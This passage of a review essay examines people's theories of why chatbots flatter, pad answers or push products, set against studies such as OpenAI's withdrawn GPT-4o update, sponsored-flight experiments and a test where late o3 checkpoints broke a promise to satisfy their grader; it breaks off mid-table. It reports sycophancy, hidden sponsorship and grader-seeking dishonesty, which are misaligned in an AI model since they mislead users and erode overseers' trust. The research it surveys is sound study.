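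Feed users also relied on experience and analogy, but technical vocabulary seems to play a larger part in theories about chatbots. It can easily mislead people who have never studied the subject. "Machine learning", for example, may suggest to them that the chatbot learns from each conversation as a pupil would, which it doesn't. Focus groups are good at bringing out such interpretations because participants have to explain themselves to one another. Those explanations may also lead a participant to adopt someone else's theory, and nobody can tell afterwards which theories people brought with them.

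### Pleasing the user

Reddit has provided the largest collection of users' own explanations for chatbots' flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) gathered 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from r/ChatGPT, an unofficial forum with about 11 million members. About 54,000 people wrote them between July and December 2025. Because many users don't know the word "sycophancy", the researchers searched for 73 related keywords from academic papers. They then read posts and comments closely and grouped what they found into themes.

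Many users detected sycophancy from the wording of replies, one of four main ways they did so. For example, some replies opened by calling a question beautiful or perfect. Some users also noticed that replies ended with offers to do more, which they took as an attempt to prolong the conversation.

Others used what they already knew. A startup founder deliberately proposed weak business ideas to ChatGPT, which supported every one. Some users pretended to be a different person and watched how the chatbot treated them. Users also gave several chatbots the same prompt, or checked ChatGPT against search engines and books. Some reported that Claude or Gemini criticized work that ChatGPT had praised. Users also noticed that ChatGPT contradicted itself when they rephrased a question. One complained that it told them they were correct whenever they objected, though they knew they sometimes weren't.

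The founder's test is probably the most informative of these, because the founder knew the ideas were bad before asking. If a chatbot praises good and bad ideas alike, its praise carries no information. Flattering words are a less reliable sign, because a chatbot can compliment a question and still answer it correctly, or endorse a false belief without complimenting anything. Comparing chatbots has a weakness too, since companies that train on similar human ratings may produce chatbots that agree with the same mistake.

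Noshin and colleagues also recorded how users explained sycophancy. Some blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback. They thought that human raters give higher marks to answers that affirm their views, and that sycophancy was an unplanned side effect. Others blamed the training text. They reasoned that people generally prefer agreement to accuracy, so a model that imitates human writing will reproduce that preference.

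Many users thought instead that OpenAI had made a business decision to keep people engaged, attract subscribers and avoid liability. One compared ChatGPT with social networks, saying that the companies behind them keep people satisfied enough to stay even when it harms them. Another pointed to a published copy of the system prompt for GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, which included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". The prompt is better evidence than a guess about motives, but these instructions are about tone, and the Reddit user inferred that they also made the model agree with the user's opinions.

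Another group held users responsible for chatbots' flattery. One wrote that a chatbot mirrors the person it talks to, so confused or contradictory messages turn it into a yes-man. Another believed that everyone's conversations shape ChatGPT, and that their own enjoyment of affirmation therefore leads it to flatter other people. That could be partly right if OpenAI uses those conversations in later training.

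The technical theory and the business theory can both be true, since a company might train on human ratings because satisfied users stay longer. People who hold different theories may still draw different conclusions. A company has a reason to fix sycophancy if it is an accident of training, but a reason to leave it alone if it is profitable. Forum posts can't show which theory is closer to the truth, but company records and tests of deployed models can.

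The researchers estimated that about 0.05% of the discussion, or around 70 of the 144,000 posts and comments, attributed sycophancy to human feedback. They counted keywords, so they would have missed anyone who described the same idea in everyday language. They gave no figure for the business theory, so their counts don't show which explanation was more common. Using the same method, they estimated that 9.96% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophantic behavior and 9.46% expressed negative ones. Sarcasm can easily distort a count of emotional words, but clearly not all users disliked sycophancy. Some who were lonely, or were dealing with trauma or poor mental health, valued a chatbot that affirmed them, and one compared this to the "unconditional positive regard" that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers recommended.

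People who discuss sycophancy on a ChatGPT forum have already noticed it. Those who believed the praise had no reason to post about it, so the study shows how people detect flattery but not how often they miss it. The researchers also paraphrased every quotation so that users couldn't be traced. As a result, readers can't study the exact wording, such as whether someone wrote that "OpenAI wants" agreement or that "it wants" to agree.

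*The Siren Song of LLMs* gives a rough idea of how many people miss flattery, because everyone in the study read the same replies. The researchers interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 scenarios. In each one, participants read a manipulative and a neutral answer to the same message and said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. In the flattery scenario, a chatbot guessed the user's IQ and placed it near the top. Only 17 of the 34 noticed the manipulation. One participant who knew little about AI said she would have believed the chatbot and assumed she was in the top 1–2%. Others read the compliments as ordinary politeness because they expected an assistant to be nice.

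Participants in this study were probably more alert than they would be at home. They saw a neutral answer next to the flattering one, and an interviewer had just asked them about manipulation. They also had no personal stake in the IQ estimate, and people may be more willing to believe praise of their own work. The overall recognition rate is also unclear. The researchers report that participants recognized 310 of 374 manipulative replies, or 83%, but that the average participant recognized about 7.5 of the 11, or 68%. The higher figure may include people who saw the manipulation only after the interviewer had explained it.

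### Holding attention and making money

Participants were much better at spotting a sales pitch than a padded answer. In one scenario, a user asked which color of light would help them sleep, and the chatbot recommended particular night lights with their prices. Of the 34 participants, 31 recognized this as manipulative. Only 19 recognized manipulation in an unnecessarily long answer to a simple coding question, which the researchers had included as an example of a chatbot trying to keep users engaged.

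People apparently suspect a commercial motive when they can see a product. Flattery and long answers may serve a company just as well, but they look like friendliness and thoroughness. A few participants did connect such behavior to a company's interests. One said a chatbot that agreed with everything was "echoing your view so you stay engaged", and another expected advertisements to be part of the business model.

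People who recognized the motive didn't always object to it. Only one of the 31 participants who recognized the product recommendations preferred the answer that contained them, but the researchers report that 8 of the 25 who recognized the manipulation in the flattering IQ estimate still preferred that answer. One of the 8 didn't entirely believe the number but found it satisfying to have one.

Participants blamed different parties depending on what the chatbot had done. When it posed as a licensed mental health counselor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it supplied a dubious list of academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. A fake license looks designed, while a false reference looks more like a malfunction, so the same person may use an incentive-based theory for one bad answer and a mechanical theory for the next.

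The company's name also affects whether people think about profit. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States aged 18 to 62. Participants went through the steps of booking a New York hotel with Google's Gemini and with ChatGPT, using invented personal details. Gemini used Google Hotels, while ChatGPT used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew a diagram of where their information had gone and explained it aloud.

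For Gemini, the drawings fell into four types:

| Role of the chatbot | What participants thought happened | Participants (of 21) | Did trust in Google carry over to Gemini? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | Gemini collects the information and leads the booking, with help from Google | 4 | No |
| Medium | Gemini is a window through which Google does the work | 4 | Yes |
| Representation | Gemini and Google are the same thing | 4 | Yes |
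| Agent | Gemini deals directly with the hotel service | 9 | Google did not appear in the data flow |

For ChatGPT, all 21 participants described an agent that dealt directly with Expedia, and none included OpenAI in the flow of data. Participants trusted ChatGPT's arrangement more than Google's and had fewer concerns about it, although Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust a single company more than a chain of companies.

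The participants who saw Gemini as Google applied their existing opinions of the company to it. One would have given Gemini payment details because she knew Google well, while another refused because of Google's record on privacy. A third said that Google stores people's data and uses it "to sell us more stuff", and that a person who isn't paying is the product. This is the seller theory, which she had formed over years of using Google.

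People may therefore be quicker to suspect a familiar advertising company than a newer one whose income they have never thought about. If so, they may trust a chatbot more because they don't know how its maker earns money, a reason that has little to do with how well it answers. The study gives only limited support for this. All participants booked a hotel, which made them think about credit cards and data, and ChatGPT could not complete a booking at the time. Expedia's reputation may also have reassured them. The interviews were about where people's information goes, so they don't show whether anyone suspected Google of slanting an answer about history or medicine.

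At least one of CNTI's interviewees called chatbots a "black box" and worried that they might promote particular products without disclosing a financial interest. Users can't easily resolve this worry by using the chatbot, because an honest recommendation for a night light and a paid one can contain the same words.

### A mind with intentions

Chatbots write in the first person and respond to what people tell them, and many users describe them as they would a person. CNTI's interviewees often said that a chatbot "knows", "thinks" or "understands". Some were clearly using these words as shorthand, but for others the words seemed to add to their confusion, because they assumed that a chatbot had read and understood its sources as a person would.

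*How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, a psychological account in In-Mind, begins with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. People do this largely by talking to one another. When a machine also answers in ordinary language, they readily apply the same habit to it and form a "theory of machine", a set of beliefs about what it can do, what information it uses and how it will behave.

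In the article's experiment, participants estimated numbers and received advice from ChatGPT. On average, they gave the advice more weight than their own first estimate. They gave it still more weight when it came with a verbal explanation or when they could ask for one, and less when the explanation contained signs that the advice might be poor. Conversation therefore increased the chatbot's influence, but participants did not accept everything they read. We can't tell from the results whether they thought of ChatGPT as a mind, or whether such a theory was the reason for its influence.

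Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* disagreed about whether a chatbot intends anything when it gives a flattering or authoritative answer. Some thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them, while others insisted it was only predicting text. A third group accepted that a chatbot has no inner states but still talked as if it could care about them or feel disappointed.

The researchers suggest that both firmer positions carry a risk. A person who sees an intention to persuade may respond as if to another human and offer trust or sympathy. A person who sees only text prediction may resist the chatbot's influence but overlook manipulation, since nothing seems to be trying to manipulate them. These guesses are reasonable, but the study did not test them. A person who suspects persuasion might instead become more guarded, as most people do with a salesperson.

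The belief that a chatbot intends to persuade can easily become an incentive-based theory, though the belief alone doesn't include a reason for the intention. Someone who thinks "it's trying to win me over" may ask who benefits and decide that the company does. Someone else may conclude that the chatbot likes them, without considering the company.

Researchers can study such impressions in much larger groups by asking people for metaphors. In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng, Angela Lee and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to give a metaphor for AI. They collected more than 12,000 responses over a year and sorted them into 20 dominant metaphors. They also measured how warm, competent and human-like each response made AI seem. Perceived human-likeness rose by 34% during the year and warmth by 41%. The metaphors and the impressions behind them accounted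 for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI, and slightly less in how willing they were to adopt it.

That is a substantial link for a single metaphor, but it doesn't show which came first. People may trust AI because they see it as a friend, or call it a friend because they have had good experiences with it. People who call AI a "thief" might be thinking of the artists whose work companies used in training, of lost jobs or of personal data, so even a hostile metaphor doesn't always contain a theory of what the chatbot is trying to do.

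### Opinions of the companies

Polls suggest that few Americans think AI companies are on their side. According to news coverage of an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, 5% of Americans thought the people or organizations developing AI represented their interests. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 76% said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and 12% said they were.

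Neither poll asked what people think a chatbot is trying to achieve when it answers them, so we can't conclude that 95% of Americans hold an incentive-based theory of chatbots. The questions were about AI in general, which includes hiring software and military systems, and about businesses that use AI as well as those that make it. A respondent could have been thinking of a bank's automated loan decisions and have no opinion about why ChatGPT praises an essay. A company can also fail to represent someone's interests without working against them.

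People use AI products despite their suspicion of the industry. In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 41% of Americans used AI tools sometimes or very often. The share who had used them to research a topic they were curious about rose from 37% in that poll to 51% in March 2026. Yet in 2026 only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 49% said only some of the time and 27% said hardly ever. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called this contradiction between use and trust striking.

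The contradiction is smaller if we distinguish trust from reliance. Someone who has received both right and wrong information may also be sensible to answer "only some of the time", though the poll can't show whether that person knows when to trust the chatbot.

### Theories, knowledge and behavior

Across several studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seemed to require a human, but they did not think it more capable or more ethical than other people did.

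The Quinnipiac University Poll appears to show the opposite. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 25% trusted its information at least most of the time, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But people who rate their own knowledge highly may not know more, and trusting information is different from being open to using a tool. Those who said they knew a great deal were also more likely to be very concerned about AI (50% compared with 31%), so they seem to have stronger opinions in both directions. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, self-rated knowledge had no clear relationship with how well participants recognized manipulation, although 34 people are too few to rule one out.

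Even where people who know more about AI are less open to using it, they aren't necessarily better at judging its answers. Someone who no longer finds AI magical might stop using it for some tasks, including ones it does well.

More direct evidence links people's theories to their behavior. Li and colleagues conclude that folk theories shape the strategies people develop for using chatbots. In Noshin and colleagues' Reddit data, about 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. One user had stopped hinting at the answer they wanted. They said that someone who tells a chatbot that bananas made them feel ill and asks whether bananas are an allergen will get a frightening answer, while a neutral question about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas will get a balanced one.

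This tactic makes sense under the people-pleaser theory, and it works whether the chatbot pleases people by accident or for profit. But the neutral question leaves out the symptom, which a doctor would want to know about. A user who applies the theory too strictly may remove useful information along with the hint.

Other users told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning. That could produce useful criticism, but a chatbot with a standing instruction to object may also object to sound reasoning, which would make its criticism as uninformative as its praise was. One user had learned to skip the compliments and read only the substance, which saves time but doesn't help when the substance itself is skewed towards the user's opinion. Some users switched to another chatbot or stopped using AI for anything personal. None of the posts show whether these users became better at telling good answers from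 bad ones.

One user's story shows how a theory can badly mislead someone who has no other evidence. ChatGPT's encouragement had convinced this user that a project would succeed. When people began to say that the flattery was intentionally designed, the user lost confidence, abandoned the project and no longer knew what was real. The theory was a good reason to ignore ChatGPT's praise but not a reason to think the project was bad, because a sycophantic chatbot praises good projects too.

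We also can't be sure that theories cause the behavior that goes with them. A user might copy a prompt from a forum because it promises better answers, and pick up the theory from the same post. Another might leave ChatGPT because it costs too much, and mention manipulation when explaining the decision later. People who already distrust large companies may be more likely both to believe that a chatbot is selling something and to check its answers. Interviews and forum posts record the theory and the behavior together, after the fact, and they lack a comparable group of people who never encountered the theory.

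A case from *The Siren Song of LLMs* also suggests that people can change their minds about a chatbot's answer without a theory of what chatbots are trying to do. In one scenario, a user had stopped taking their medication and felt they were on a spiritual path, and the chatbot told them how proud it was. One participant found this heart-warming. She then read another answer to the same message, which warned that stopping medication without guidance can be risky, and began to wonder whether the choice was wrong. She felt the first answer had deceived her, though nobody had told her how developers train chatbots or how companies profit from them.

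## Records and tests of what chatbots are trained and paid to do

A theory about a chatbot's incentives can help users tell good answers from bad ones only if it predicts which answers will be bad. Company documents and tests of models make it possible to check such predictions.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users, and withdrew it within days because it was too agreeable. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users.

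Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

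People who thought ChatGPT flattered them because users rewarded flattery were therefore partly right about this version. However, a user who watched only for compliments would have missed some of the harm. According to OpenAI, the update also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update did well in OpenAI's pre-release tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had liked it. This fits both main theories on Reddit, since the sycophancy was a side effect of training and was released because managers gave weight to what users liked. It doesn't support the stronger claim that OpenAI intended to make the model flatter users. The company's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy,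 and it began to reverse the update three days after completing the release. But OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the thumbs data contributed.

### Ratings that favor agreement

Well before the GPT-4o update, researchers suspected that ratings teach chatbots to agree with users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants that their makers have since replaced. When a user questioned an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

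"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of chatbots' tendency to agree with users in 15,000 pairs of answers collected by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Each pair was labeled with the answer a person preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favored truthful answers.

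In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), working at Meta, used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three collections of human ratings agreed with the user. They note that agreement is often appropriate, because users are often right. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

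| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred answers that agreed with the user when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, while Community Alignment raters slightly preferred answers that agreed less. Whether human ratings reward inappropriate agreement therefore depends on whose ratings a company uses, and users usually can't find that out.

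Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of users worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. People who let a chatbot remember them might therefore get more agreement with their mistaken claims.

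A chatbot can also please users by leaving things out. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of people's posts with their replies when the poster was the user. The models often softened or withheld negative judgments in these replies. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it. Such an answer can be one-sided even if every sentence in it is true, so fact-checking it wouldn't reveal the problem, but asking for the best opposing arguments might.

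### Training for warmth

Chatbots can also become more agreeable without any reward for agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models to imitate the new replies, then tested the models on general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

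On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The difference rose to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on a cold, direct version of the same replies. These models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer, so the extra errors probably came from the warmth rather than from retraining itself.

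A user who thinks chatbots try to please people would correctly expect more errors after revealing a mistaken belief. But the warm models also did worse on plain medical questions, where that user would have no special reason to doubt the answer.

This doesn't mean people should always trust the less friendly of two chatbots. The researchers compared versions of the same model. Chatbots from different companies differ in many ways besides friendliness, and the friendlier one may well be more accurate. Messages that combine sadness with a factual question may also be rare in everyday use.

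### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can make a model favor its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, over the user. People who say a chatbot wants to please usually mean that it wants to please the user. The study tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training.

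They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then attempted a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
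|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. In tests of coding style, later versions also increasingly followed the grader's preferences, even when these conflicted with what users wanted.

These versions were not finished products, and Højmark and colleagues note that a model may behave differently in ordinary chat than in tasks that resemble its training. The people-pleaser theory could therefore work fairly well for a conversation about a user's essay but badly for a programming task. A programmer may have more reason to look for code that passes its tests but ignores an instruction than for flattery.

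In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue against calling language models sycophantic, because a sycophant flatters people to gain an advantage and models have no interests or social goals. They prefer "complacent", meaning that models tend to leave users' claims unchallenged because their training data, reward signals and design favor agreement. Developers can still be sycophantic if they use this tendency to keep customers comfortable.

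The choice of word could affect which answers people check. Sharma and colleagues found that the assistants often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked. "Complacent" fits this behavior better than "flattering". Someone who imagines a flatterer may expect agreement only where there is something to gain, and be less careful when asking who wrote a poem.

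It fits the GPT-4o update less well, since the updated model urged people to act impulsively, which goes beyond failing to challenge them. The late version of o3 also changed its behavior based on what it had learned about the grader. That resembles acting for a reason, but doesn't show that the model wanted anything. Researchers can avoid the dispute by defining sycophancy as a pattern of behavior, without assuming a motive.

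### Advertisements and sponsored recommendations

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published that month, OpenAI promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. It also promised not to sell users' data to advertisers. If OpenAI keeps these promises, the seller theory is right that part of OpenAI's income comes from advertising but wrong that advertising influences ChatGPT's answers.

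Other companies could ask a chatbot to favor sponsors in the answers themselves. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged each model to favor certain airlines but didn't require it to. The model could recommend a sponsored flight or one that cost about half as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

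In a second test, users asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and on average the models hid the sponsorship in about 65% of these cases. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. A user who suspected a sales pitch and checked these facts would have found nothing wrong, because the bias was in which flight the model promoted and what it left out.

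Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with 12 models, including two from the original study, and again found frequent sponsored recommendations. The exact rates depend on the judge. Three language models put the share of sponsored recommendations in the same 1,000 replies at 47%, 65% and 71%.

They also tested whether the amount of money at stake changed how often GPT-3.5 Turbo made sponsored recommendations. Raising the booking site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The model tended to favor sponsors when the company encouraged it to, but someone who expected it to push harder when the company earned more would have been wrong.

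Maier and colleagues then added a short request to the user's message. The table summarizes each request and gives the share of answers that still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request | Ten open-weight models (free to download) | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
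| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking the chatbot to be independent worked worst, even though it addresses the conflict of interest most directly. Asking for a table worked best, but that request also tells the chatbot to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, which almost dictates the answer. The table request suits choices where the user knows what matters and the chatbot has all the options.

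The sponsored flight was also never the better choice in these tests, so a user could have chosen perfectly by rejecting every sponsored flight. The results therefore show that users can avoid this bias, but not that the requests help them tell good sponsored offers from bad ones.

Some users may not think to compare offers. When the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders and a user described financial distress, the open-weight models promoted the lenders in 95.8% of replies and the OpenAI models in all 200 of theirs. Maier and colleagues didn't test whether a request from the user would prevent this.

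### Keeping people talking

There is less evidence that companies train chatbots to prolong conversations. OpenAI's list of what its reward signals take into account includes whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The list doesn't include time spent in ChatGPT, but OpenAI didn't present it as complete.

OpenAI tests a model with a small number of users before release and looks at their ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and their "usage patterns". It doesn't explain what "usage patterns" include. If they include how long people chat, a model that prolongs conversations could have an advantage at this stage even if no reward signal in training favored long conversations.

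In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether people do what they came to do, and that it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. In its advertising rules, it again denied optimizing for time spent. These statements count against the simplest version of the attention-holder theory, but not against the idea that OpenAI wants people to come back. That goal gives a company reason to make answers both pleasant and correct, so knowing about it is little help in predicting which answers will be wrong.

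The theory does predict padded answers and offers to continue the conversation, which can waste a user's time without being false. But short answers aren't necessarily safer. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals (an average of 734 characters, compared with 877) and made more mistakes.

### Rewards for guessing

Chatbots also make confident errors when they have no user opinion to agree with and nothing to sell. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues argue that training and testing reward guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and none if it says it doesn't know. Developers who want high scores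 therefore have a reason to build models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling models how confident they need to be to answer and penalizing wrong answers accordingly. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If t is 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then average 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points by guessing, so it would do better to say it doesn't know. A model with an 80% chance should still answer, because it would average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points.

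"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes many of the gaps in knowledge behind chatbots' errors to pretraining. For example, a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

OpenAI's summary of the paper illustrates the problem by comparing two of its models. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. GPT-5 Thinking Mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

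This account is based on incentives, but users don't commonly report it. Someone who believed it would be more careful with exact dates, references and details about little-known people, even when the chatbot sounded neutral. That could help them tell correct answers from wrong ones, because users can often recognize an obscure question without knowing its answer. But they might also reject a correct detail that the chatbot had just looked up.

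### Which errors each theory predicts

The table compares the seven theories that users commonly hold with the two accounts from research, one about guessing and one about graders. Some entries are based on the tests above and others on how developers build chatbots.

| Theory | Errors it predicts correctly | Errors it misses or wrongly predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Store of facts | Missing or outdated information | Misses invented references and answers that change when the user objects |
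| Script | Standard refusals that come from a filter | Wrongly predicts that everyone gets the same answer to the same question |
| Word predictor | Plausible but false details | Wrongly predicts failure on tasks that the chatbot can do well with tools |
| People-pleaser | Praise for weak work, agreement with false beliefs, missing counterarguments | Misses errors on questions that reveal no opinion; casts doubt on deserved praise |
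| Attention-holder | Padding and unnecessary offers to continue | Misses short wrong answers; casts doubt on long answers that need their length |
| Seller | Expensive sponsored products and hidden sponsorship, where a company asks the model to favor sponsors | Misses errors on topics with nothing to sell; wrongly predicts false prices |
| Mind | Tactful replies that hold back criticism | Wrongly predicts that the chatbot will give the same opinion whoever asks |
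| Rewarded for guessing | Confident errors about obscure facts | Misses flattery and sponsored recommendations; casts doubt on obscure facts that the chatbot has looked up |
| Sides with its grader | Work that passes automatic checks but breaks an instruction | Misses errors in ordinary chat that come from agreeing with the user |

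## Mathematical models of a user who knows the chatbot's incentives

A user can know that a chatbot flatters people and still not know how much to discount its praise. Someone who reasons perfectly and knows how often the chatbot flatters could use probability theory to calculate the exact discount.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her answer to a yes-or-no question is right, and she consults an impartial adviser who is right 80% of the time. The adviser will agree with her 80% of the time if she is right and 20% of the time if she is wrong. Agreement is four times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong, so it multiplies the odds that she is right by 4 and raises her belief from 50% to 80%. An objection divides the odds by 4 and lowers her belief to 20%.

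If half of the adviser's replies are automatic agreement, the adviser agrees 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 of the time when she is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 of the time when she is wrong. Agreement then multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which moves her belief from 50% to 60%. Automatic replies never object, so every objection still reflects the adviser's judgment and changes the odds by a factor of 4.

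| Share of replies that agree automatically | Belief after agreement | Belief after an objection | Chance of an objection if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 75% | 20% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 52% | 20% | 8% |

Flattery makes objections rarer but doesn't weaken them. The right response is therefore lopsided: she should discount praise and keep heeding objections.

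Someone who distrusts the adviser in general discounts both its praise and its objections. Suppose the woman starts out 70% sure of her answer, half of the replies are automatic praise, and she treats everything the adviser says as if it were right only 60% of the time. Praise raises her belief to 78%, as it should. But an objection lowers it only to 61%, so she keeps her answer, when it should have lowered her belief to 37% and changed her mind.

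### Learning how often a chatbot flatters

Users of real chatbots have to work out for themselves how often the chatbot flatters them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who knows neither this rate nor whether a particular claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true.

In each round of conversation, the user voices an opinion chosen at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot privately receives two new pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. It reports one of them at random when its reply is impartial, and whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced when its reply is flattering. One version of the chatbot can invent this flattering evidence, while the other must choose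 between the two pieces it received. The user then revises her belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

The model has four levels of reasoning:

- Level 0 is a chatbot that always replies impartially.
- Level 1 is a naive user, who takes every chatbot to be like that.
- Level 2 is a sycophantic chatbot, which picks the replies that would most reassure the naive user.
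- Level 3 is an informed user, who knows how the sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how often it flatters. She begins by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 flattery rates. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

Each report changes a naive user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so she reaches that point once reports favoring the falsehood outnumber those favoring the truth by 12. With an impartial chatbot, this happens in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations. Flattery makes it much more likely because early misleading reports raise the chance of later ones. Suppose the chatbot may invent evidence and flatters in half of its replies. At the start, 55% of its reports favor the truth. Three reports in a row favoring the falsehood lower the user's belief in the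 truth to 23%, so she mostly states the false view, and the flattering replies support it. Now only 41% of reports favor the truth, and her belief in it will probably fall further.

If every reply flatters, half of the naive users become certain of the false claim, because the chatbot's reports only echo whichever opinion they voiced first. A chatbot that invents evidence at random misleads naive users less often than the flattering one at every rate above zero, so agreeing with users does harm beyond that of the false reports themselves.

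A chatbot that can't invent evidence can still flatter the user by choosing which evidence to present. When the user voices the false view, at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time, so a flattering chatbot can support the view that often, compared with 40% for an impartial one.

| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
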